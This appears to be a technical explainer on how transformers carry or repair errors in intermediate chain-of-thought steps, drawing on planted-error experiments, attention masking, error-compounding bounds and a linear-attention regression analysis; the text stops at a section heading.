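# Whether transformers can correct a wrong intermediate estimate by going back to the original inputs

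## Intermediate estimates, raw inputs, and the ways an error can be repaired

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind most current language models, can work through a multi-step problem by writing out the steps in order and using each result in the next. If a result is wrong, the original numbers are usually still in the text the model is processing, so a later step could in principle use them to recalculate the value and reach the right answer. Researchers have looked for this behaviour in small transformers trained on regression or arithmetic, in networks that run the same layers repeatedly, and in ordinary language models.

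The *raw inputs* are the original data or question. An *intermediate estimate* is a value that the model produces along the way and then uses in later steps. For example, suppose a shop has 3 boxes of 7 pens, the owner gives 4 pens away, and the model is asked how many are left. The raw inputs are 3, 7 and 4. The intermediate estimate should be 3 × 7 = 21, and the answer should be 21 − 4 = 17. Now suppose the model's working contains 3 × 7 = 24.

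### How a transformer writes its steps

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or digits. It computes a probability for every possible next token from the tokens so far. A program picks one, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the longer text. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) writes this step for the answer as y_j = LM([x, r, y_<j]), where x is the question, r is the reasoning, y_j is the next answer token and y_<j is the part of the answer already written. The model's input includes the question x at every step.

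The reasoning r is the *chain of thought*. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) made the technique widely known by putting worked solutions in the prompt so that the model would write out its own steps. This relies on *in-context learning*, in which the model infers a rule or a format from examples in the prompt without changing its weights.

Attention lets a new token draw on earlier ones. In each layer, every position in the text has an internal state, a long list of numbers, from which the network computes a query q, a key k and a value v. To update position i, the network computes exp(q_i · k_j / √d) for every position j up to and including i, where d is the number of entries in the key. It divides each result by their total to get weights that add up to one, then uses those weights to sum the values v_j. The same formula applies to the 7 in the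 question and the 24 in the chain, since both are earlier positions with keys and values. The model has to learn during training how much weight to give each.

A model that can attend to an input may still attend to it only weakly. Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, studied models that answer questions about images. In cases that the model got wrong when the question came before the image and right when it came after, the answer position's attention to the question peaked at 0.068 in the first order and 0.148 in the second. In the first order, hundreds of image tokens separated the question from the answer.

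### What can follow a wrong step

To see what a model does with a wrong step, an experimenter can plant one. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, start from a chain that led to a correct answer, change one step, delete everything after it and make the model continue from there. With the pens, the model would have to carry on from "3 × 7 = 24". Three things can happen:

- *Error propagation*: the model writes 24 − 4 = 20.
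- *Silent bypass*: the model answers 17 and makes no comment on the 24.
- *Explicit correction*: the model writes something like "wait, 3 × 7 is 21" and goes on to 17.

Propagation is easy to identify. Two human annotators working for Jia and Mu agreed on whether the error had propagated in all 500 continuations they checked. Bypass and correction are much harder to tell apart. Jia and Mu had a language model sort the 15,336 continuations that had not propagated the error, and the share it counted as bypass ranged from 4.0% to 89.2% depending on how they worded the instructions.

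The text of an explicit correction also may not be what produces the model's final answer. Zhao, Sun and colleagues altered numbers in the steps before a "wait" passage and then asked for the answer. In one of their examples, the re-check in the chain was right, but the model still gave a wrong answer. A right answer after a "wait" could therefore, in principle, have been produced in some other way.

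All of this concerns a model still in the middle of its chain. Reviewing a finished answer in a new turn is different because, as Jia and Mu point out, the model can then derive everything again from the question.

### Partial repair of numerical estimates

In a chain of whole numbers, each step is either right or wrong. When an intermediate value can be slightly off, a model can also partly correct it.

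*Discounting* means giving the estimate a fixed weight below one. Suppose the next step takes half of the written product and half of a product recomputed from the question. The result is ½ × 24 + ½ × 21 = 22.5, which leads to an answer of 18.5. The error of 3 in the estimate becomes an error of 1.5 in the answer. In general, an error e in an estimate with weight λ adds λe to the answer. The model doesn't need to detect errors, since it applies the same weight to good and bad estimates. But if it doesn't add a recomputed product, discounting shrinks a correct 21 to 10.5. A low weight is then worth using only if the estimates are noisy enough to justify that loss.

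*Refinement* means updating the estimate against the raw inputs at every step. Call the current estimate x and let each step close half the gap between it and the question:

x_new = x + ½ (3 × 7 − x)

Starting from 24, the estimate goes to 22.5, 21.75 and 21.375, and after k steps the error is 3/2^k. The method isn't useful for multiplication, since the term in brackets already contains the answer. It is useful for problems like fitting a line to data, where measuring how badly an estimate fits is easier than finding the best one directly. A single discount leaves the same fraction of the error in the answer however many steps follow, while each refinement step reduces the error further. But refinement needs the raw inputs, or a faithful summary of them, at every step.

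### What training rewards

The standard way to train a model on chains is *teacher forcing*, which *Energy-Based Models with Applications to Speech and Language Processing* (2024) traces to Williams and Zipser in 1989. During training, the model predicts each token from the correct tokens before it, but in use it predicts from tokens it generated itself. *Controllable AI* (2026) lists as advantages stable gradients and the ability to process all the steps in parallel, since every correct step is available at once. However, training never includes an error made at one step and carried into the next. This mismatch between training and use is called *exposure bias*.

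In the pens example, a model could learn to subtract 4 from the last written result, or to return to the question, multiply again and then subtract. Both rules give 17 on correct chains, so they earn the same training loss, and the first takes less computation. Nothing in the data directly favours the second rule, which would still give 17 if the written product were wrongly 24. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) describes this as an implicit signal that "all preceding steps are correct", and concludes that a model trained this way never learns to recover. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) also notes that a teacher-forced model has been trained only on correct trajectories.

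A model trained only on correct contexts may still learn to recover from errors. *Generalization in Generation* (2019) treats exposure bias as a question of generalisation. Correct contexts appear in training because maximum-likelihood training breaks a sequence's probability into one factor per token. How the model behaves in an unfamiliar context depends on what it learned, which may be the second rule. Large language models have also trained on some text in which people catch their own mistakes. The missing incentive is a reason to expect errors to propagate, but only an experiment can settle whether they do in a given model. Scheduled sampling can supply the incentive by starting with correct histories and gradually replacing them with the model's own outputs during training.

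### Where the correct value could come from

Suppose the model does reach 17 after the planted 24. Somewhere it found a 21, or the means to make one.

The transformer may have gone back to the raw input tokens. In that case, attention retrieves the 3 and the 7 from the question, and the layers multiply them again.

The model may have used a correct earlier step. If the chain had already mentioned "21 pens in all", for example, it could copy the 21. To test how much such evidence matters, Yee, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, planted three kinds of error in GPT-4's solutions to arithmetic word problems. They changed a number that had already appeared correctly, the first appearance of a newly calculated result, or both a calculated result and its later repetition. GPT-4 recovered most often from the first kind and least often from the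 third. The planted 24 is an error of the second kind, so the model has no earlier 21 to copy and has to calculate it. The first kind includes both numbers from the question and numbers from earlier reasoning, so the result doesn't show which of the two GPT-4 relied on.

Chains also tend to repeat the question. The pen chain contains "3 × 7", so a later step could recompute the product without going back to the raw inputs. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, found this pattern in Qwen2.5-7B. Their problems look like "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3", and three solved examples in the prompt teach the model to restate each equation before evaluating it. They replaced the model's internal states at one equation with states from a run on a different problem. The swap changed the value the model wrote next when they made it at the restated equation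 in the chain, but had almost no effect at the original equation in the question. By that point, the raw inputs affected Qwen2.5-7B's answer through the copy in the chain. Some other model families did show a weak effect at the original equation.

The remaining possibility is that the model corrects the error using an internal state computed before the error appeared. When the model processes "3 × 7 =", it computes a prediction for the next token. If an experimenter then writes 24, that computation stays in memory. If it already encoded 21, later positions can still attend to it.

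Huang and Liu (2026), in *When Every Choice Is Correct*, give a clear example of earlier internal states affecting a model's later output even when the text so far is identical. They asked the small model Qwen3-4B for a number between 1 and 30. Raising the activity of one neuron just before the answer changed it from 17 to 15. Both runs wrote the digit 1 first, and the edit ended before the model processed that digit, so only earlier internal states could have carried the edit's effect to the second digit. This is one selected case, and on a new prompt the same edit left the answer at 17.

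Other work shows that a model's internal states can hold a correct value even when its output is wrong. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports that a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on internal states, identified the right value in 73.9% of trials where the model had chosen a wrong one, 37 times the chance rate. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) likewise reports recovering correct digits from internal states within written chains of reasoning.

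Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, moved hidden states from a written chain into a second run that had to answer the same problem directly. With Llama 3.1 8B, at least one such transplant led to the right answer for 99.5% of problems, including all but six of those on which the chain itself had failed. This figure somewhat overstates how useful the states are, because the experimenters tried every token of the chain at about half of the layers and counted a problem as solved if a single transplant worked. Chance explains only some of the successes, since 20.7% of the successful transplants still worked when random vectors of the same size replaced them.

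A probe may be able to read a value that has no effect on what the model writes. Yuan (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained a probe that told wrong chains from correct ones with a score of 0.95, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But transplanting states from correct chains into wrong ones made the output incoherent, and accuracy fell to zero. The transplant may have failed because it was crude, so this result doesn't prove that models make no use of the signal. Still, finding the signal is poor evidence that a model repairs its errors.

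When test questions have been published, a model may also repair an error by recalling the answer from its training data. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for silent repairs in unaltered chains of thought and found them only on questions that had probably leaked into the training data.

### Taking the raw inputs away

The model could reach 17 in many ways, so a right answer does not prove that it used the raw inputs. To show that it did, an experimenter has to introduce the error deliberately and then interfere with the raw inputs as well.

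One way to test whether a model goes back to the original inputs is to change them. Suppose a question about boxes of pens has the answer 3 × 7 − 4 = 17, and the chain contains the planted error "the boxes hold 24 pens" but not the 3 × 7 needed to recompute the total. The experimenter then changes the 7 in the question to a 9. An answer of 23, which is 3 × 9 − 4, would suggest that the model used the question. An answer of 20 means that it followed the planted value, and 17 means that the old 21 survived somewhere. Changing the 7 to an 8 wouldn't work, because 3 × 8 − 4 is also 20. The experimenter should also keep the internal states from the original run of the chain. If the model processes the chain again under the new question, the new states will also contain information about the 9, and an answer of 23 could come from them instead of the question.

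*Making Reasoning Matter* (Paul, West and colleagues, 2024) tested the effects of the question and the reasoning chain separately. It changed the question while holding the chain fixed, to measure the question's direct effect on the answer, and then changed the chain while holding the question fixed. On school mathematics problems, changing the question lowered GPT-4's accuracy by 30 points and changing the chain lowered it by 21. For the older ChatGPT, the drops were 1 and 56 points. Paul and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 tended to treat the altered steps as incorrect and continue with correct ones. This is consistent with a return to the raw inputs, but they did not change the question and the chain together, so the correction could also have come from internal states.

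The other way is to mask the raw inputs. The experimenter sets the attention score between chosen positions to minus infinity, which makes the attention weight zero. In *CASE*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) did this between the question and the answer tokens in Llama-3.1-8B, leaving the multiple-choice options visible. They scored how readily the answer changed when they swapped the question but kept the chain fixed. Masking lowered this score from 0.358 to 0.018 on one set of science questions and from 0.324 to 0.028 on a harder set, while accuracy changed by less than two points. For these questions, the chain and its internal states were nearly enough without direct access to the question. Wang and colleagues state that the mask does not remove what those states absorbed from the question while the model was writing the chain.

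The same leak appeared in the image models of Abhinandan and colleagues. Cutting the answer's link to a question placed after the image lowered accuracy by only 5.6 points. They explain that the question's content could still reach the answer through intervening tokens that had already attended to the question. Cutting the link to a random stretch of text of equal length made almost no difference, so the 5.6-point drop was specific to the question.

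When the error is planted, the mask's starting point matters. A mask that starts just after the 24 blocks direct reading of the inputs but leaves the earlier states intact. Deleting the masked part of the question and rerunning the chain also removes those states, leaving only the chain's text. Either way, the mask has to cover the 3 and the 7 but not the 4, because the chain has not used the 4 yet and the model would fail without it for a reason unrelated to repair. The control applies the same mask to a chain that says 21. If the masked model turns 21 into 17 and 24 into 20, while the unmasked model turns 24 into 17, the repair depended on the raw inputs. If the masked model still turns 24 into 17, it had another source for the correction.

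## When an early error grows and when it fades: general bounds

According to a well-known argument, language models can't be reliable over long outputs. If each token has a probability e of being wrong, and one wrong token ruins the answer, then an answer of n tokens is right with probability (1 − e)^n. With e = 0.01, that is about 0.37 for 100 tokens and 0.13 for 200. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, calculates that the chance of a correct answer falls to half at roughly 70 tokens when the error rate is 1%, and at roughly 700 when it is 0.1%.

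The argument predates today's language models. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* traces it to work on imitation learning and structured prediction by Kääriäinen in 2006 and by Ross and Bagnell in 2010. In imitation learning, a system learns to copy an expert's actions, and a typical failure is a self-driving car that slowly drifts off the road. Yann LeCun, a computer scientist at New York University and then also at Meta, made the argument famous for language models. Miranda credits LeCun's 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, and LeCun opened his case with the argument in a March 2023 public debate, the NYU Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness' *Do Language Models Need Sensory Grounding for Meaning and Understanding?* A Japanese notes page, *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, reproduces the thread in which he defined e as the probability that a token leaves the tree of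 correct answers. He added that training can reduce e but can't remove the problem.

LeCun's slides, quoted in PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, include the condition "assuming independence of errors". According to Sawtell-Rickson's *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (2025), LeCun called this a strong assumption in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. Fridman asked in reply whether the process could correct itself.

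Fridman's question is more damaging than the objection about independence, because the formula doesn't require independent errors. In *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*, e is the chance of a wrong token when every earlier token is correct, and success means matching a single reference answer token by token. Under these definitions, the probability of success is (1 − e)^n whether or not the errors are independent. But this is the probability that the output contains no error at all, so a chain containing "3 × 7 = 24" counts as a failure even if it ends with the right answer, 17 pens. Treating the formula as the probability of a right final answer requires assuming that no error is ever repaired.

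Some replies to the argument keep that assumption and don't need a later step to undo an earlier mistake. Arbuzov (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argues that only about 5% to 10% of tokens really depend on distant context, and that the others become easier to predict as the text grows. Suppose an answer of 1,000 tokens has 50 such key tokens, each with an error rate of 1%, and the rest are almost always right. The chance of a flawless answer is then 0.99^50, or about 61%, compared with 0.004% under the simple formula. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) cites a proof that standard next-token training can avoid error amplification entirely if the model can represent the true distribution. If it can't, efficient training methods can reduce the amplification only up to a limit.

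### Adding repair

Miranda's alternative does need one. The chain is always in one of two states, on track or off track, and it can move in both directions. Let e be the chance that a correct state becomes wrong at the next step, and r the chance that a wrong state becomes correct. If w is the probability of being wrong now, then the probability at the next step is

w_new = (1 − r)w + e(1 − w)

The share of wrong states, w, settles where new errors balance repairs, at w = e/(e + r). With e = 0.01 and r = 0.1, that share is 0.01/0.11, or about 9%. After 100 steps, the chain has about a 91% chance of being on track, compared with 37% if r is zero. Most chains of that length will have gone wrong at some point, but most of those will have recovered.

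A planted error starts the same chain in the wrong state. At every step, the gap between the probability of being wrong and its long-run share is multiplied by 1 − e − r, here 0.89. The probability of being wrong falls from 100% to about 37% after ten steps and 18% after twenty. A planted error near the end of a solution is therefore more likely to reach the answer than one near the beginning, even if the model is equally good at repairing both.

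These results depend on r. If r were 0.001 instead of 0.1, the long-run share of wrong states would be 91%, and repair would hardly help. Assuming a constant r is also a strong assumption, since an error may become harder to repair once several later steps have used it. Miranda proposes fitting the two models to success rates at different lengths. The systems Miranda has in mind include a verifier, such as the proof checker Lean, that rejects a bad step so that the system can try again. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* likewise suggests a wrapper that checks the output and backtracks. In both cases, something outside the transformer detects the error. A transformer that rereads its question might have an r above zero without such help, but the two-state model can't show where a repair came from.

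### Separating the last step from the path to it

The two-state model also treats every error as equally bad, so it can't describe errors that grow or shrink. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought*, track the size of errors by comparing the path a model takes with the path it would have taken if every answer had been right.

They describe a chain of thought as K questions, each with an answer. A *chain rule* produces each new question from the original prompt and all the earlier questions and answers, and an *answer map* gives its answer. The model's answer map is f, and the always-correct one is g. For example, they split 7 × 26 into four questions and answers: 7 × 2 = 14, 10 × 14 = 140, 7 × 6 = 42, and 140 + 42 = 182.

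Suppose the model answers 15 to the first question and makes no other mistake. It goes on to 10 × 15 = 150, then 7 × 6 = 42, then 150 + 42 = 192. The last addition is correct, but it is the wrong addition. Zhang and colleagues split the expected error of the final answer along this line:

- The *oracle-trajectory risk* is the error the model makes on the final question when the path leading to it was correct. Here the model would answer 182 to "140 + 42", so this part is zero.
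- The *trajectory-mismatch risk* is the difference between the model's answers to the final question on its own path and on the correct one. Here it is 192 − 182 = 10.

The total risk is at most the sum of these two risks, provided that the loss function obeys the triangle inequality and the chain rule leads to the right answer when every step is answered correctly. The first risk reflects the benefit of a chain, since the last question can be much easier than the original one. The second reflects the drawback of a chain, and is the one that concerns an early error.

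### When no bound is possible

The maximum mismatch depends on how sensitive each part of the process is. Zhang and colleagues call the answer map φ-stable if moving a question by some distance moves the model's answer by at most φ times that distance. A step of the chain rule is δ-stable if it satisfies a similar limit in which each input, whether the original prompt or an earlier question or answer, has its own weight, and the weights add up to at most δ. The loss function has its own constant, λ.

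If any one of the three lacks such a limit, the mismatch risk can be arbitrarily large, even if the model's answers are all within a tiny distance of the correct ones, the other two parts are very stable, and the oracle-trajectory risk is zero. One proof uses a chain rule that branches. The correct first answer is 0, and the model's is very slightly above it. The second step asks one question if the answer is exactly 0 and a far-off question otherwise, so the tiny error leads the model to the wrong question. Another proof uses a loss that counts any discrepancy, however small, as a complete failure.

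Ordinary reasoning often includes branches, such as "If the remainder is zero, the number is divisible." A model that is nearly right about the remainder can be completely wrong about what to do next. The theorem shows that good accuracy on individual steps doesn't guarantee a good final answer. It doesn't show that such failures are frequent, since Zhang and colleagues built the examples to be as bad as possible.

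### The amplification factor

With all three limits in place, errors can be followed from step to step. Let d be the largest distance between the model's answer and the correct answer to the same question. The first question comes only from the prompt, so it is the same on both paths, and the first answers differ by at most d. The next questions then differ by at most δd. Their answers differ by at most φδd because the questions differ, plus another d because the model may err again. Repeating this up to the last question gives a sum:

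α = 1 + φδ + (φδ)² + … + (φδ)^(K−2)

Zhang and colleagues call α the *amplification factor* and prove that the trajectory-mismatch risk is at most (λφδ/2) × α × d. The sum is the right formula for α whenever φ is at least 1 or δ is at most 1. A chain of K = 11 questions has ten terms:

| φδ | Amplification factor for K = 11 | How it grows with more steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 2 | levels off at 2 |
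| 1 | 10 | by 1 per step |
| 2 | 1,023 | roughly doubles per step |

If the loss is the distance between two answers, then λ = 2. A model that is off by at most 0.01 on any question could then end up off by about 0.01, 0.1 or 20 because of the mismatch.

The separate terms show what happens to a single early error. When φδ = 0.5, each step passes on at most half of it, so less than a thousandth remains after ten steps. The total error levels off above zero only because the model keeps making new errors. When φδ = 1, an error can stay the same size indefinitely, as in a running total, where an early mistake of 3 is still a mistake of 3 at the end. When φδ = 2, even a very small early error can grow to dominate the answer. As with discounting, an error can fade without any step detecting it.

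The product φδ is misleading when φ is below 1 and δ is above 1. A step of the chain rule can build on an earlier question instead of an earlier answer, which multiplies the mismatch by δ without first reducing it by φ. If φ = 0.5 and δ = 2, their product of 1 would give a factor of 10 for eleven questions, but the correct factor is 512. In the worst case, an error enters through an answer and then doubles from each question to the next. A chain that keeps rewriting an equation before evaluating it could carry an error forward this way, even if the model's evaluations tend to reduce differences.

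Zhang and colleagues also prove that their bound is tight, meaning that for any values of the constants, some chain reaches it. Real chains may stay well below it. They did not measure φ or δ in a trained transformer, so we can't tell from the theorem whether errors fade in a given model. Their theory also assumes a fixed number of steps and no randomness in the choice of tokens.

### What rereading the question contributes

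The original prompt is an input to every step of the chain rule, and it's the same on the correct path and the mistaken one. In the proof, each input's weight multiplies the distance between its values on the two paths. That distance is zero for the prompt, so only the weights a step puts on earlier questions and answers add to the mismatch.

This is a reason to expect raw inputs to help, but it is an inference from the theorem's setup. Zhang and colleagues don't draw it, and their bound uses the full δ, including the prompt's share. If φ = 1, δ = 1 and every step puts all its weight on the chain, the amplification factor for eleven questions is 10. If every step after the first moves half its weight to the prompt, the effective δ is 0.5 and the factor falls to about 2.

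A step that reads the prompt but still depends on the chain as much as before passes on the same error, so to reduce the error it must shift weight from the chain to the prompt. If it shifts all the weight, the mismatch disappears, but so does any benefit from the earlier steps. Some procedures can rely on both, such as gradient descent on a regression problem, where the data correct the estimate at every update.

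The multiplication example shows that a model can go back to the raw inputs without repairing an earlier error. The third question, 7 × 6, comes straight from the prompt, so the wrong answer of 15 to the first question doesn't affect it. But the last step adds 42 to the faulty 150, so the final answer is still wrong, at 192. To repair the error, a step would also have to go back to the prompt for the 7 and the 2.

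### When the question itself is wrong

Raw inputs protect against errors in the chain only if the inputs are correct. *Bounds of Chain-of-Thought Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a paper at the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, studies chains that start from a perturbed question. It models a chain as h_k = f(h_{k−1}, x), where h_k is the model's internal state after step k and x is a vector that represents the question, so every step reads x again. A change in the previous state changes the new state by at most γ times its size, and a change in x changes it by at most C times its size.

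If the input x is off by an amount p, each step keeps at most γ times the old error and adds at most Cp of new error. When γ is below 1, old errors fade, but each step rereads x and brings in the same error again, so the total can approach Cp/(1 − γ).

The refinement rule for the pens works this way, with γ and C both ½. Each step closes half the gap between the estimate and the question's product. Suppose the model misreads the question as 3 × 8 and the chain contains the correct 21. The rule then moves the estimate to 22.5, then 23.25, and eventually to 24. When the model has misread the question, relying more on its inputs moves a correct estimate further toward the wrong answer.

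The theorem of Wang and colleagues limits the error after K steps to

(Aγ^K + C(1 − γ^K)/(1 − γ)) × p

where A is the largest ratio between the error after the first step and p. They conclude that longer chains reduce the effect of a perturbed input but never eliminate it, even with infinitely many steps. The first half of this doesn't follow from the formula. The bound falls as K grows only if A is larger than C/(1 − γ). But the first step starts from the same zero state with or without the perturbation, so by their own definitions A is at most C, and the bound rises towards its limit or at best stays level. For A = C = 1 and γ = 0.5, it goes from 1.5p after one step to 2p. The second half is sound as a statement about what the theorem can guarantee, and the misread pens show a case where the error does remain.

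Their experiments fit the conclusion better than they fit the formula. They gave four language models 11 to 29 differently worded prompts for each set of questions and measured how much the answers varied, from 0 (all the same) to 1 (all different). As they increased the number of reasoning steps they asked for from 1 to 16, the variation fell at first and then levelled off. They estimated γ to be below 1 for every model and question set. But the theory treats γ as fixed for a given model, and the estimates for Qwen3-8B were 0.754 on competition mathematics and 0.015 on graduate-level science questions. The estimates also assume that the bound holds as an exact equation, so they are weak evidence that errors shrink at each step.

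Rewording a problem is also a mild perturbation, because it leaves the numbers, and so the right answer, unchanged. A longer chain of reasoning may help the model interpret the problem the same way each time. A wrong number in the question is harder to overcome, because even a model that rereads it can't tell from the number alone that it should be different.

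## Two-step regression: a model that gives its own estimate less weight

The bound of Zhang and colleagues implies that a step passes on less of an earlier error if it shifts weight from the chain to the original prompt. In a small enough problem, one can calculate how far training will shift that weight. Cui, He and colleagues (2025) did this for a two-step chain in *A Theoretical Understanding of Chain-of-Thought*. They concluded that a transformer that still has access to the original inputs during the second step has "better error correction ability" than one that sees only its own estimate.

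The formulas support part of this claim. The raw inputs pull the answer back towards the right value when someone plants a wrong estimate, but mostly don't when the model makes the mistake itself, because it calculates the correction from the same examples that misled it.

### The task

Each prompt contains D solved examples and one query. An example has three parts:

- x, a list of d random numbers, each from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.
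- z = β₁x₁ + … + β_d x_d, or βᵀx for short.
- y = z + noise, where the noise has mean 0 and variance σ².

The list β holds d hidden weights whose squares add up to one. It is the same for every example in a prompt but differs between prompts, so the model has to infer it by in-context learning. For the query, the model is given only x. It first writes an estimate ẑ of z, then uses ẑ to write a prediction ŷ of y.

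We can think of z as the true value of a quantity and y as an imprecise reading of it. The loss is the average squared difference between ŷ and the query's y. No model can predict the noise in the query's own reading, so the loss can't fall below σ². In this task, predicting y well means predicting z well, so once the model has ẑ, it has nothing left to work out.

### Filtering

The paper responds to an earlier theory, from *Dissecting Chain-of-Thought* (Li, Papailiopoulos and colleagues, 2023), in which later steps never see x. Li and colleagues studied transformers that learn a small neural network from examples in the prompt. Each example lists the network's input, the output of every layer and the final output. For their main theorem, they construct a transformer that handles each layer in two phases. In the *filtering* phase, it keeps only the inputs and outputs of the layer it is predicting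 and sets the rest of the prompt to zero. It then fits that layer by gradient descent, as in an ordinary regression problem, and moves on to the next.

With filtering, the transformer needs far fewer examples to learn a two-layer network. For a network with d inputs and k hidden units, the number of examples grows with the larger of d and k instead of with their product. The drawback is that a step that predicts the second layer from the first no longer has access to x.

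Li and colleagues also found filtering in a trained model. A small version of GPT-2 learned chains of six steps, each multiplying a list of five numbers by one of four fixed matrices. They replaced every entry that a given step didn't need with random numbers. The error on that step stayed the same, so the model wasn't using the original x there. But they always supplied correct values for the earlier steps, so the test doesn't show how the model would have treated a wrong one. Because all four matrices preserve length, a model that applied them correctly to a wrong first value would carry an error of the same size to the end.

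### The two versions of step two

Cui and colleagues call the filtered procedure *Stepwise ICL* (in-context learning). One model predicts ẑ from the examples' x and z values, and a separate model then predicts ŷ from ẑ and the examples' z and y values. In *Coherent CoT*, one model does both steps, and the x values stay in the prompt during the second step.

The model is a single layer of linear attention. It leaves out the exponential and the division that turn attention scores into weights adding up to one, and uses the scores themselves. In step one, the score of example i is the dot product xᵢ·x, which is large when the example's x resembles the query's. Both versions compute

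ẑ = (1/D) Σ zᵢ(xᵢ·x)

With many examples, this average approaches the true z.

In step two, Stepwise ICL applies the same method to z and y. The result is ŷ = mẑ, where m = (1/D) Σ yᵢzᵢ estimates the slope from z to y. The true slope is 1, but with few examples m may be 0.9 or 1.1.

Coherent CoT can score the examples by their x as well as by their z. Its prediction is a weighted sum:

ŷ = a × (1/D) Σ yᵢ(xᵢ·x) + r × mẑ

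The part with weight a predicts y from the raw inputs, without using ẑ. The part with weight r is the Stepwise prediction. Coherent CoT is identical to Stepwise ICL when a = 0 and r = 1, so with its best weights it does at least as well. Cui and colleagues prove that a = 0 and r = 1 are never the best weights, so Coherent CoT with its best weights always does better.

### Finding the best weight

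Their loss formula contains the term (a + r − 1)², which doesn't shrink as the number of examples grows. With many examples, the two weights therefore have to add up to one, so a = 1 − r. The rest of the formula, without terms that shrink faster than 1/D, can then be arranged as

loss = σ² + (1/D) × [d − 1 + σ² + 2(1 + r)² + (d − 1)σ²(1 − r)²]

The weight r appears twice, and the two terms pull in opposite directions.

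The term 2(1 + r)² is a reason to keep r low, because step two tends to repeat the error of step one. In the simplest case, d = 1, β = 1 and there is no noise, so x, z and y are all the same number. If the average of xᵢ² over the examples is 1.1 instead of 1, ẑ is 10% too large. m is the same average, so it is also 1.1, and the Stepwise prediction mẑ is 21% too large.

The term (d − 1)σ²(1 − r)² favours a high r. A direct prediction from x picks up noise from the examples' y values in all d directions of x, although only the direction of β matters. The z values already combine x into the one relevant number, so predicting through them avoids the noise in the other d − 1 directions.

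Write s for (d − 1)σ². The derivative of the bracket with respect to r is 4(1 + r) − 2s(1 − r), and setting it to zero gives

r = (s − 2)/(s + 2) and 1 − r = 4/(s + 2)

For d = 5 and σ² = 1, s is 4 and r is 1/3. The best model gives its own estimate a third of the weight and the raw inputs two thirds. With D = 40 examples, its loss is 1.258, against 1.325 for Stepwise ICL. In general, the gain over Stepwise ICL is 16/(D(s + 2)), which is 0.067 here. A model that used only the raw inputs would have a loss of 1.275, which is three quarters of that gain.

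The balance changes with the noise. For d = 5 and D = 40:

| σ² | s | Weight on the estimate | Weight on the raw inputs | Loss, Stepwise | Loss, Coherent | Loss, estimate ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | −0.33 | 1.33 | 0.556 | 0.423 | 0.431 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.813 | 0.713 | 0.713 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.325 | 1.258 | 1.275 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.78 | 0.22 | 4.400 | 4.378 | 4.650 |

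As the readings get noisier, predicting directly from x becomes less accurate, and the best model relies more on its estimate. It therefore reduces the weight on its estimate most when the data are fairly clean.

A much simpler strategy, copying ẑ as the answer, would have a lower loss than all three. Since y is z plus noise, the loss would be σ² plus the expected squared error of ẑ, which is (d + 1)/D. With σ² = 1, that comes to 1.150. Coherent CoT can't do this because Cui and colleagues fix in advance that step two adds up the examples' y values. If the same attention layer could add up their z values instead, it could repeat step one and reach 1.150. A weight of 1/3 is best only under this restriction, which forces the model to relearn from noisy y values that y follows z.

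### Planted errors and the model's own errors

Cui and colleagues argue that when ẑ is wrong, the lower weight on it and the attention to x limit the effect of the error. They describe this as "a form of self-correction".

The same weights apply to a planted error. Suppose the true z is 1, the model's own calculation would also give 1, and an experimenter writes 1.3 in its place. If m is exactly 1 and we ignore the noise, the direct prediction from the raw inputs is still 1, so the answer is ⅔ × 1 + ⅓ × 1.3 = 1.1. The error shrinks from 0.3 to 0.1. In Stepwise ICL, the answer would be 1.3. The two procedures differ only in whether step two can use x, so in this model the partial recovery clearly comes from the raw inputs.

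Now suppose that nobody interferes and the examples themselves mislead the model, so that it calculates 1.3. The direct prediction is (1/D) Σ yᵢ(xᵢ·x). Since each yᵢ is zᵢ plus noise, this equals

(1/D) Σ zᵢ(xᵢ·x) + noise

and the sum in front of the noise is exactly the formula for ẑ. The direct prediction is the same estimate over again, with noise on top. It also comes to about 1.3, and the answer is ⅔ × 1.3 + ⅓ × 1.3 = 1.3. The error reaches the answer at full size.

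The error can even grow, because m tends to err in the same direction. In the example where the average of xᵢ² was 1.1, weights of ⅔ and ⅓ would give ⅔ × 1.1 + ⅓ × 1.21, or about 1.137. An estimate that was 10% too large would therefore lead to an answer nearly 14% too large, compared with 21% for Stepwise ICL. Coherent CoT doesn't repair ẑ, but it has a lower loss because it relies less on a badly estimated slope.

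The raw inputs could correct the model's own errors only if they contained evidence that the estimate hadn't already used. A second batch of examples, reserved for step two, would provide such evidence, since its random errors would differ from those of the first batch and partly cancel them. A slip in arithmetic, however, can be corrected without new evidence. If a model miscalculates 3 × 7, the question still determines the right product, so a second attempt can succeed.

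Even with planted errors, the model only gives ẑ less weight. Training fixes r, so an error of 0.3 adds 0.1 to the answer, and an error of 30 adds 10. A model that detected errors could compare ẑ with its direct prediction and ignore ẑ when the two were far apart. Coherent CoT can't do this, because ŷ is a linear function of ẑ.

### When the weight is negative

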